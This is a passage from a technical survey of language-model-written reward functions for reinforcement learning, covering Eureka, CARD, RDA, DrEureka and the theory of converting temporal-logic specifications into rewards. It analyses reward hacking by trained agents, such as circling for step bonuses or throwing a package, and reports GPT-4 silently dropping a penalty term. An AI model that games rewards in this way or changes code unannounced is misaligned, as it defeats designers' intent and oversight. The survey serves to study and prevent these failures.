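In the kettle task, training on the expert reward led to an 11% success rate. After GPT-4 revised that reward once, the rate rose to 91%. Success here means that the hands brought the spout to the bucket, since neither the two reward programs nor the fitness function has a term for water or for tilting the kettle. If one program in a batch had taught the hands to pour and another only to hold the spout in place, Eureka would have had no basis for choosing the first, and would have rejected it if pouring made the spout's position less steady.

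In the door task DoorOpenInward, the description asks the agent to close an open door, but the fitness function requires the door handles to be more than 0.5 apart. This mismatch may be a misprint, but it matters because the model reads the description, while the fitness function determines which of its programs are kept.

Selection removes some faults. A per-step bonus like the one in Claude Haiku's DoorKey code tends to produce agents that don't finish, so the program gets low fitness and probably loses to another in the batch. This makes a repeatable reward much less dangerous inside the loop than outside it. However, the search makes a flaw in the fitness function more dangerous, because Eureka tries dozens of programs and keeps whichever one exploits the flaw best. If the faulty brick-height test in Popov and colleagues' stacking task had been the fitness function, a reward that taught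 the arm to flip the brick would have won.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function "may not fully align with human intent". In one experiment they replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments on a running humanoid, whose first gait resembled a squat jump. Most of the 20 people they asked preferred the resulting gait. The person also had to watch the code, because GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso in the third version and removed it in the fourth without saying so. The person noticed and asked for it back.

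### Cheaper use of the same success test

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a system designed to avoid most of Eureka's training runs. CARD uses the simulator's success flag to sort the episodes from one round of training into successes and failures. When the language model revises the reward, CARD recomputes the reward for these stored episodes and trains a new policy only if successes usually score higher than failures (the threshold is 80%).

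CARD matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka.

The check can miss rewards that are open to hacking, because it compares the average reward per step while training maximises the total. Sun and colleagues use the average because failed episodes are often longer than successful ones and can accumulate more reward for that reason alone. Suppose a success earns 2 points over 20 steps, or 0.1 per step, while a failure earns 0.05 per step over 500 steps. The reward passes because the success has the higher average, but the failure collects 25 points in total, which is reward flooding. CARD also can't test a reward against behaviour that no earlier policy has shown.

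### People as judges

Before Eureka, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model much less freedom. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the motion, such as the height of the robot's body. It then turns this description into settings for reward terms that engineers wrote in advance. The total reward is

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)),

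where each rᵢ measures the gap between the robot's state and a target ψᵢ, n turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is 0, and wᵢ is a weight. For body height h, the gap is h − ψ. The model chooses terms, weights and targets, but can't invent a new term.

This system uses a planner rather than a trained policy. The planner repeatedly works out the next few actions that would earn the most reward, so a user sees the motion immediately and can correct it in words. The user judges the motion, and there is no automatic search against a fitness function. For their experiments, however, Yu and colleagues wrote a success criterion for each task. Lifting an object, for example, meant keeping it above 0.4 m for one second, a criterion that signal temporal logic can express directly. The system could do 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a version in which the model called ready-made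 skills instead of setting rewards.

Rewards in this form are easy to read. When Ma and colleagues adapted the method for comparison, the entire reward for their humanoid was three lines that set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading of 0. That reward had a normalised score of 0, no better than training on the fitness function alone. Yu and colleagues say the fixed terms trade flexibility for stability.

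In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the model writes free-form code, as in Eureka, but a person's comments guide the revisions. After each round of training, the person watches a video of the agent and looks at the learning curve, without seeing the code. When the model was asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, it wrote a reward that left the robot on its back. The person commented that the torso should face the other way, and the next version worked. Such comments can supply a requirement that nobody thought to write down, as long as the video shows that it isn't met.

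For their main result, Xie and colleagues used the benchmarks' success tests to judge 17 robot-arm tasks. The generated rewards, written without any human comments, did about as well as expert rewards or better on 13 of them. Six locomotion tasks had no such test, so the researchers watched 100 episodes of each and agreed on which ones had succeeded. By that standard, the success rate was at least 94% on each of the six.

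### Language models as judges

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) regard Eureka's need for a human-made fitness function as its main limitation. Their system, LEARN-Opt, has a language model write the success measures as well as the rewards. The model writes three small programs from descriptions of the robot and the task. Each program measures the agents' behaviour and ranks the candidate rewards, and LEARN-Opt selects the reward with the most votes.

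Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and a version of Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. LEARN-Opt's clearest gain was on the cabinet task, where the score was the share of time steps with the drawer open.

| Reward | Best of ten searches | Average of ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| LEARN-Opt | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Eureka | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Original hand-written reward | 0.36 (single reward) | |

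Results varied so much between training runs that even the difference between 0.52 and 0.26 is uncertain. For both systems, the average search did worse than the original reward on all five tasks. It was therefore important to pick the best of the ten, which Cardenoso and Caarls did with measures they had written themselves. A user with no human-made measure couldn't have chosen that way. Cardenoso and Caarls also tested a version that used the human measures during the search, and its average result was better on four of the five tasks. On the evidence so far, a language model can replace the human specification during the search, with some loss of performance, but people still needed their own specification to find out whether it had worked.

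It takes much more work to write a reward that distinguishes a trot from a canter than one that measures forward speed. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that can watch video, to compare each trained robot's movement with the one requested. It stores every reward program in a tree, along with its results and the video model's comments, so the language model can return to an earlier version when a change makes things worse. At the end, ROOT selects the policy whose recorded description best matches the request.

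The result was then assessed in three other ways: measurements from the simulator, scores from a panel of three different video models, and people's comparisons of pairs of videos. Across seven tasks, the panel's scores for ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the best competing system. People preferred ROOT in 51–63% of comparisons, depending on the task and excluding ties, a fairly modest advantage.

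These experiments also update the results for the older systems, which Sadikoglu and colleagues reran with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model than the original GPT-4. The table gives accuracy for a four-legged robot, measured in a simulator.

| System | Trot | Pace | Canter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 9.8% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| Text2Reward | 78.1% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Eureka | 79.6% | 74.9% | 0.8% |
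| CARD | 79.5% | 76.1% | 19.1% |
| ROOT | 86.8% | 78.4% | 70.5% |

ROOT's elaborate search performed about as well as most of the older methods on trotting and pacing. The large gaps are in cantering, a less regular three-beat gait. These gaps are hard to interpret because each system selected its policy by its own rules, and Eureka's result depends heavily on the fitness function it receives. The accuracy figures also come from repeated tests of one chosen policy, not from repeated searches, whose results Cardenoso and Caarls found to vary widely.

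A video model can be a poor judge of movement. Sadikoglu and colleagues also evaluated LAPP, a system that trains agents on a language model's preferences between recorded movements. The panel gave LAPP's trot 3.94 out of 5, but its measured accuracy was 0.0%. That measure multiplies scores for survival, speed, foot contact and smoothness, so one complete failure brings it to zero, but Sadikoglu and colleagues agree that video ratings alone can't establish correct coordination. Their own prompts instruct the language model to rely on the simulator's measurements when these conflict with the video description, so the loop still includes numerical measures chosen by people.

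Other recent work keeps the written success measure and changes the search. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from Eureka and Text2Reward. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that writing one reward for a whole task, as these methods do, makes the code complicated and the search long. Its method divides the task into short subtasks and generates a reward for each. This resembles a reward machine with a separate reward function in every state, and it needs a reliable test for when each subtask is complete.

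## How reward code written by language models fails

A search like Eureka's discards most of the reward programs it generates without recording what was wrong with them. Auditors need to know, because different faults need different repairs and some are much harder to notice than others. Wang and colleagues, whose DoorKey rewards served as an example earlier, studied these faults by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for 13 simulated tasks: nine MiniGrid puzzles, two robot-arm tasks and two tasks in which a robot runs or hops. They repeated most experiments ten times, with a newly written reward each time.

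### Bugs, failed learning and reward hacking

An agent trained with generated reward code may do badly because the code has a bug and computes something its author didn't intend. The agent may also learn little from the reward, so that its reward and success rate both stay low. The third possibility, and the only one that counts as reward hacking, is that the agent learns the wrong behaviour, so that its reward rises but its success rate doesn't.

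Bugs, failed learning and reward hacking can occur in any combination, because a bug is a cause and the other two are outcomes. Eureka's quaternion term didn't compute what its comment described, but it still led to a good policy. Code without bugs can also lead to reward hacking.

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted the two outcomes separately on 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rewards, using either Eureka or URDP, a later system that also tunes the weights of the reward terms numerically.

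| System | Reward and success both near zero | High reward, failed task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% of rewards | 10.4% of rewards |
| URDP | 12.6% of rewards | 4.7% of rewards |

Failed learning was at least twice as common as reward hacking in both systems. In one task, two hands had to lift a pot, and the reward included the pot's lifting speed at each instant, a signal so noisy that the agent learned nothing. In another, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the agent hacked the reward by holding them slightly open without ever finishing. Success rates alone would not distinguish these two failures.

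These percentages cover generated rewards in general, and a search would discard many of the bad ones. Low reward and low success can also mean that training went badly with a good reward. Scoring recorded behaviour avoids this ambiguity because it requires no training. Yang and colleagues recorded 25 successful and 25 failed runs of a human-operated robot on each of three tasks, then checked whether a reward scored the successes higher. Rewards that DeepSeek-V3 wrote in one attempt scored the success higher in only 54% of pairs, barely better than guessing, so the rewards were at fault. But the test compares average reward per step, so, like CARD's check, it can miss reward that accumulates over a long failed run.

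### The arithmetic of reward flooding

Reward flooding was one of the two faults that Wang and colleagues saw repeatedly in Haiku's code. In the clearest case, a reward function for DoorKey on an 8×8 grid added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to collect plenty of reward by walking in circles, and it reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

Holding the key forever was worth 1.0 with a discount factor of 0.99. With the same discount factor, a bonus of 0.02 on every future step is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0.

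Reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1 and ends the episode, which stops the bonus. So even an agent right next to the goal can get more reward by turning away. The agent's distance from the goal doesn't change this, because it collects the bonus on the way there anyway.

A circling agent gets somewhat less than 2.0 because it receives no bonus for turning. If it takes three forward steps for every turn, the bonus is about 1.5. The bonus exceeds the goal reward after roughly 110 steps, so a very short time limit would have removed the incentive to circle.

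More generally, a bonus of b on every step adds up to a discounted total of b / (1 − γ) if it never stops, and it is safe only if that total is less than the reward for finishing. For a goal worth 1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus must be less than 0.01 per step. The limit is lower for a bonus that stops well before the goal, like Haiku's key-holding bonus.

The limit also depends on the discount factor γ, which is in the training settings, not the reward code. If an engineer raised γ to 0.999 to make the agent plan further ahead, the same 0.02 would be worth up to 20, and the limit would fall to 0.001. An auditor who has the reward function but not the training settings can't tell whether a small bonus is harmless.

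Removing one repeated bonus doesn't stop the language model from adding another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first revision removed Haiku's key-holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which raised success in trial runs from 29% to 67%. The second added more exploration bonuses and reached 78%. The last removed the continuous exploration bonuses and used the agent's progress only to reset a counter that triggered a penalty if the agent stayed put for 60 steps. Full training on this version reached 99% success.

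### Misread interfaces and weak bonuses

The other recurring fault was code based on wrong assumptions about the simulator. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left, 1 for turning right and 2 for moving forward. Haiku sometimes got these numbers wrong, or used variables that the simulator wasn't guaranteed to supply.

Such bugs may not crash the program. Haiku's DoorKey code gives each variable lookup a default value, so a misspelled or invented name can mean the agent never receives a bonus. From the outside, the reward then seems not to help the agent learn. A swapped action number is worse, because it could reward the agent for turning on the spot.

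These errors largely came from poor documentation. Wang and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that explained all seven actions, the format of the agent's observations and every available variable. They gave it to Haiku and to two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every first and final reward function then passed an automatic check for syntax errors, undocumented variables and invalid action numbers, though such a check can't catch a valid action number used with the wrong meaning. DeepSeek also produced 29 intermediate attempts that the system rejected, mostly because it couldn't find a function in the answer or because the code tried to import a forbidden module. These failures only required a retry, since the rejected code never reached training.

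More information didn't always help. One variable, `event_text`, describes the latest event in words, such as "opened door". Removing it made little difference in DoorKey. In KeyCorridor, a harder puzzle in which the agent has to find the key to a locked room, success rose from 55% to 87% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the descriptions led Haiku to write overly specific rules. The difference could also be due to chance, since each version had five runs, with different generated code in each.

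Another listed fault is weak shaping, where the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. It was rarer, and hard to distinguish from training that hadn't worked.

### Good and bad first attempts

To repair faulty rewards, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes on each new function and used simple rules to check its average reward and success rate for signs of trouble. They gave Haiku its old code, these two numbers, any warnings from the rules and a fixed list of common mistakes, and Haiku wrote a new version. After up to three revisions, they trained a new agent for 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates for some of the MiniGrid tasks.

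| Task | No shaping | Haiku's first attempt | After refinement | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last three tasks, the agent did better without shaping than with Haiku's first attempt. Where agents can already learn from the built-in reward, shaping mainly adds opportunities for mistakes.

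The average of 58.3% for DoorKey 8×8 had a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points. That is close to the maximum possible for such an average, so most runs must have ended near either 0% or 100%. The variation came from the reward code. When Wang and colleagues retrained agents ten times on one reward function, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 when they kept the random seed for training fixed and switched between ten functions.

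They then trained with every combination of five reward functions and five seeds. In DoorKey, they attributed 96% of the variance to the choice of function, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%. In KeyCorridor, the estimate was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%. So at least in DoorKey, one successful reward function from a model is little evidence that the next one it writes for the same task will succeed.

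### How much the diagnosis contributed

The gains from refinement could have several causes. When revising its rewards, Haiku had more tries, saw training results and received the list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback to separate these effects.

| What Haiku received when revising | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
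| The same numbers and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The numbers, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement in KeyCorridor came with the fixed list. The list includes advice, such as not adding per-step bonuses, that an engineer could give the model before any training. The specific warnings may have helped further, but ten runs weren't enough to establish that.

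In a stricter comparison, the first attempt had the same complete documentation and general advice as the revisions, and each pair of runs started from the same function.

| Model | Task | First attempt | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
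| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weaker evidence against refinement than it sounds. For Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, four of the ten pairs improved and six tied. With only four differences, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/16 = 0.125, or 0.75 after the correction, so it could not have found a significant improvement, however large the gains were.

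The 86.7% for KeyCorridor also looks lucky. Smaller reruns of the standard procedure, with three to five seeds each, averaged between 35% and 71%. A simple search with no diagnosis did at least as well as diagnostic refinement for the same number of model calls and training episodes. The search generated two rewards, revised the better one twice and kept the best of the four. It averaged 98.4% in DoorKey and 61.7% in KeyCorridor, while diagnostic refinement averaged 94.6% and 46.5%, though these differences were within the noise too.

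There is good evidence that the quality of generated reward code varies greatly and that clear instructions improve it. It is not yet known whether telling the model what went wrong also helps.

### False alarms

One rule, meant to detect reward hacking, warned Haiku if an agent's average reward was above 0.5 and its success rate was below 20%. This catches the circling agent, but it can also catch an agent that is learning properly. One of Haiku's revised DoorKey functions gave 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for opening the door. An agent that had mastered these two of the task's three steps but rarely reached the goal would receive about 1.0 and trigger the warning.

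Wang and colleagues suspected that the rule was raising false alarms when they switched it off and average success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. In DoorKey, success barely changed. But they ran each version only three times, and switching off a different rule, meant to detect stalled learning, lowered success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%. That rule needed more than 1,000 episodes before it could issue a warning, and the trial runs had only 500, so switching it off could not have caused the drop. The 29-point rise is therefore weak evidence that the first rule was raising false alarms.

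The evidence is much clearer for the running and hopping robots. These tasks have no success test, so the software recorded a success rate of zero every time, although a good run could earn a reward of around 2,000. The rule therefore flagged reward hacking after every trial, and Haiku responded by removing parts of the reward that worked. For the hopping robot, refinement with this rule reached a score of 525, compared with 882 from training on the simulator's default reward for the same total number of episodes. A replacement rule based on the trend in reward eliminated the false alarms but didn't make refinement reliably better than the first attempt.

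### Successful runs that ignore the instructions

A success test can work exactly as written and still accept the wrong behavior. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid that would walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. With a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package to the target. The benchmark's success test checked only whether the package arrived, so it counted the throw as a success.

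They argue that Eureka can't repair such a reward because different behaviours look identical in its numerical feedback. Eureka reports every component of the reward, but this reveals a fault only if some component measures it. If nothing in the code measures contact with the package, throwing and pushing can produce similar numbers.

The RDA system lets the language model look at how trained agents behave. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions. RDA trains an agent on each one. GPT-5 then examines images from the agent's runs, scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward function with the best average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

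In the package task, an early RDA reward produced a robot that leaned on the box with its torso. It delivered the package every time. GPT-5 noticed the weak contact from the hands and changed the code, condensed here:

```python
def hand_contact_score(hand_pos):
    d = norm(hand_pos - rear_point)       # distance to the back of the box
    return exp(-5 * d) * behind(hand_pos) # near 1 if the hand is behind the box

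left = hand_contact_score(left_hand_pos)
right = hand_contact_score(right_hand_pos)
bilateral_contact = min(left, right)
reward_box_forward = forward_motion * bilateral_contact
```

The last line is a sensible fix, because moving the box now earns little reward unless both hands are in place. But despite its name, `bilateral_contact` measures how close the hands are to a point on the back of the box, so a hand hovering 10 cm away still scores about 0.6. A robot could hold its hands near the box and keep pushing with its torso. The images might reveal that in the next round, but someone reading only the variable name would probably miss it.

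Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. They gave Eureka the same language model, instructions and training budget as RDA. GPT-4.1 watched videos of the final policies and rated how well each followed the instruction, on a reported scale of 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Reward | Followed the instruction | Passed the success test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
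| Tabletop | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tabletop | Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Hand-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed instructions much better than Eureka's but succeeded slightly less often. This would be expected if Eureka's agents were taking shortcuts that the success test allowed. In another experiment on two tasks, adding the visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82, so the images probably account for most of the gain.

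The size of that gain is less certain because one OpenAI model chose the rewards and another graded the results. Lee and colleagues used a different model as the grader to reduce bias, but both models could miss the same flaws, as the video models in Sadikoglu and colleagues' panel may have done with LAPP's trot. An agent selected because it looked right to the first model could therefore get an undeserved good grade from the second.

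Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball consistently discouraged RDA's agents from trying to throw it at the basket. Popov and colleagues' robot arm had the same difficulty when it held on to its brick and never stacked it.

### Rewards without safety requirements

A faulty reward may cause no visible trouble until the policy is used outside the simulator. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Eureka to train policies for real robots. GPT-4 was given two prompts for writing rewards to make a small four-legged robot run forward at 2 metres per second. One contained only that goal. The other also included the fact that the policy would control a real robot, and requirements for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 m, smooth leg movements and joints kept away from their limits.

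| | Without the safety instruction | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in the reward | Forward speed, smooth actions, little rotation | Forward speed, torso height, upright posture, joint limits, smooth actions |
| How the terms combine | Added together | Multiplied together |
| Speed in simulation | 1.83 m/s | 1.70 m/s |
| Speed of the real robot | 0.0 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot ran with its hip and three of its feet dragging along the ground. The real robot couldn't move forward that way. GPT-4 had included smoothness in the reward without being asked, but it hadn't required the robot to hold its body up. Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking because of a similar missing requirement.

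When a reward adds its terms, extra speed can make up for bad posture. The other reward multiplies its terms, which makes it hard to exploit in this way. Its height term is exp(−5 × height error), so a torso 20 cm too low reduces the entire reward to about 37% of its value, however fast the robot runs.

Eureka's search would have selected the wrong reward, because the fitness function here measured only how closely the robot's speed matched the target, and the dragging gait scored higher. Ma and colleagues point out that simulated robots can often gain speed by overexerting their motors or moving unnaturally, so selection tends to favour rewards that leave safety out. They considered adding safety penalties afterwards, but somebody would have to define each one, and too large a penalty could make the robot overcautious.

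The experiment compares only one final reward per prompt, so it can't show how often GPT-4 omits something important. It also doesn't show that a general request for safety is enough, because the successful prompt named a torso height and several other specific requirements, all of which came from people who knew the robot. Differences between the simulator and the real world also mattered. When Ma and colleagues trained the robot on the safer reward in simulations with varied friction, mass and other physical properties, its average speed in the real world rose from 1.21 to 1.66 m/s.

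In their prompt for another task, in which a robot hand turns a cube, they asked for a rotation speed of only about 0.25 radians per second. They had found that the simulator sometimes produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed, and a reward for spinning as fast as possible could have taught the hand to exploit those errors. GPT-4 would have had little chance of discovering the errors from the task description and source code.

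## What theory says about turning specifications into rewards

Much of the trouble with generated reward code comes from its numbers, such as a walking bonus of 0.02 that outweighs the goal. A temporal logic formula has no bonuses, but someone still has to convert it into rewards, and the conversion can change the task. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely when this happens, though some of their theorems matter less in practice than they seem to.

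### From formula to reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.
2. Join the automaton to the environment, so that one combined state records where both of them are.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions of the combined system.
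4. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it.

The DoorKey formula, F(key ∧ F(door open ∧ F goal)), becomes an automaton with four states. Each state stands for the part of the formula that still has to come true.

| State | Still required | Moves on when |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | F(key ∧ F(door open ∧ F goal)) | the agent has the key |
| q1 | F(door open ∧ F goal) | the door is open |
| q2 | F goal | the agent is at the goal |
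| q3 | nothing | never (the run is accepted) |

If several labels are true at the same step, the automaton passes through several states in that step. The automaton resembles the reward machine that GPT-4o wrote for this task, except that it doesn't return to an earlier state when the agent drops the key, because the formula requires only that the agent held the key at some point.

In the combined system, called the product, a state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. An action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the state the automaton moves to after reading the labels for that step, and with probability 0 otherwise. Training on the product doesn't require knowing these probabilities, because the simulator supplies s′ and a short program updates q.

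The simplest reward is 1 for the transition into q3 and 0 for every other transition. Without discounting, a policy's average return then equals its probability of satisfying the formula. Reward flooding is impossible because the agent can collect this reward only once.

### A reliable policy that loses to a fast one

However, training usually discounts future rewards. Suppose policy A reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, while policy B always reaches it in 50 steps. B is more likely to satisfy "eventually goal". But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, A's return is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81 and B's is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so training favors A.

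| Discount factor | Return of A | Return of B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.61 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.95 | B |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |

The preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.9974. Raising γ to 0.999 therefore fixes this example, but it wouldn't help if the reliable route took 500 steps, because B's return would fall to 0.61 again. A designer who doesn't know how long the reliable route takes can't choose a safe value of γ.

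The discounted reward and the probability of satisfying the formula are a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because they rank A and B in opposite orders. Some designers would be happy with A because they want a fast robot, but the preference for speed comes from the discount factor, which an auditor reading the formula would not see.

The problem disappears in an environment without randomness. There, a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation either reaches the goal or doesn't, and discounting only favours the faster of the policies that reach it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, whose software converts formulas into reward machines, assume deterministic environments for this reason.

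Alur and colleagues proved that no choice of rewards solves the problem in general. They consider a small environment in which the designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities. For any reward machine and any fixed discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is worse at reaching the goal than another policy. This happens because, for the first thousand steps, a route that reaches the goal very late looks the same as one that never reaches it. By the time the two differ, discounting has shrunk any reward for the difference to almost nothing.

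The proof doesn't depend on the reward machine having finitely many states, so it covers any reward computed from the history of the run, including one computed by Python code. A designer therefore can't avoid this limit on discounted rewards by switching from formulas to code.

One way around it is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. A machine can give a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal, and 1 on every step from then on. A then averages 0.9 and B averages 1. Alur and colleagues show that this works for every "eventually" formula over simple labels, and that a mirror-image machine works for every "always" formula.

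In a task with a step limit, an even simpler solution is to stop discounting. The expected return is then the probability of success within the limit. But the policy needs the remaining time as an input, and a single late reward is still hard to learn from, which is why designers added shaping rewards to DoorKey.

### Tasks that never end

Some formulas describe tasks that never finish. For example, G F dock requires a patrol robot to return to its dock again and again forever. For these formulas, researchers use automata that read infinite sequences. The simplest kind, a Büchi automaton, marks certain transitions as accepting and accepts a run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The objectives that such automata can express are called ω-regular (omega-regular), and they include every objective that LTL can express.

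An obvious reward is 1 for each accepting transition. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this measures how often the transitions happen, which is irrelevant to the formula. For example, a policy that always makes an accepting transition every ten steps averages 0.1 per step. A policy that makes one at every step in half of its runs and never in the other half averages 0.5, so the reward favours it even though it fails half the time.

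An earlier method, published by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, used a Rabin automaton, which has a list of acceptance conditions and accepts a run that meets any one of them. Each condition requires certain good transitions to occur infinitely often and certain bad ones to eventually stop. The method turned each condition into its own reward function, which rewarded the good transitions and penalised the bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy could satisfy the formula with certainty, maximising one of these rewards, with suitable settings, would find such a policy.

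Hahn and colleagues disproved this with a grid of four squares. The agent starts in one corner, the two squares next to it are safe, and the square diagonally opposite is forbidden. The agent can rest or move to a random adjacent square. The formula requires it to settle permanently on either safe square and never enter the forbidden one. Moving once and then resting is enough to satisfy the formula.

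The automaton has a separate condition for each safe square, so each reward function gives reward for settling on only one of them. An agent that lands on the other safe square has a reason to leave, and leaving takes it either back to the start or into the forbidden square. If each direction is equally likely, the chance x of ending on the rewarded square satisfies x = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2)x, so x = 2/3. Training on either reward would favour a policy that fails a third of the time over one that always succeeds.

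This error matters for auditing because the formula and the automaton were both correct, so checking them would not have revealed it. Later work has moved away from Rabin automata. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) repeats that the translation fails, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes turning a Rabin condition into a reward as difficult, if not impossible.

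Hahn and colleagues' repair uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting transitions, so there is no list of conditions to choose from. Whenever the agent makes an accepting transition, the modified environment sends it to a final success state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. Training maximises the probability of reaching that state. A policy that keeps making accepting transitions eventually reaches it, however rarely it makes them.

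The reward can now credit policies that violate the formula. For example, a policy that makes 20 accepting transitions and then gets stuck forever violates the formula, but with ζ = 0.9 it still reaches the success state with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. With ζ = 0.9999 that probability is only about 0.002, but even a perfect policy then needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it succeeds.

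Hahn and colleagues prove that every ζ above some threshold gives the right policy. But the threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning system normally doesn't know. Alur and colleagues report that in practice people pick a large default value and hope it is large enough.

The long wait for a reward is also a problem because it requires long training episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) shortens the wait with a scheme equivalent to a biased form of discounting. Alur and colleagues describe a scheme of this type that discounts only at steps that give a reward, so waiting does not reduce the reward's value, which removes the reason policy B lost to policy A.

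### A general translation, at a price

Alur and colleagues left open whether long-run average rewards could handle all of LTL. They had shown only that no single machine that reads just labels can handle "infinitely often" in every environment, because a rare event barely affects an average even if it recurs forever.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) settled the question in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. They first show that rewards without memory, which depend only on the current step, aren't enough. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that makes one visit and a car that never goes both end up driving elsewhere forever, so their long-run average rewards are the same and the reward can't favour the car that made the visit.

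A reward machine that takes the environment's states and actions as input does have enough memory. Le and colleagues' machine lists every transition the agent has seen and uses the list to find loops of behaviour that would satisfy the formula if the agent repeated them forever. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows a chosen loop. Any policy that maximises the average of this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best.

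This is the strongest positive result for formal specifications, and it needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. But it requires a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, which rules out most robots. The machine can also be enormous, since just 20 possible transitions give about a million possible lists of what the agent has seen. An auditor wouldn't read a transition table that large, and would have to read the formula instead and trust the theorem and the software that implements it.

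### What an agent can learn in finite time

Even when a specification is translated perfectly into a reward, the agent may be unable to find the best policy. Le and colleagues show that it can eventually learn one by solving a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. From some round onward, every policy in the series is optimal for the average reward, but the designer can't tell when that round has been reached.

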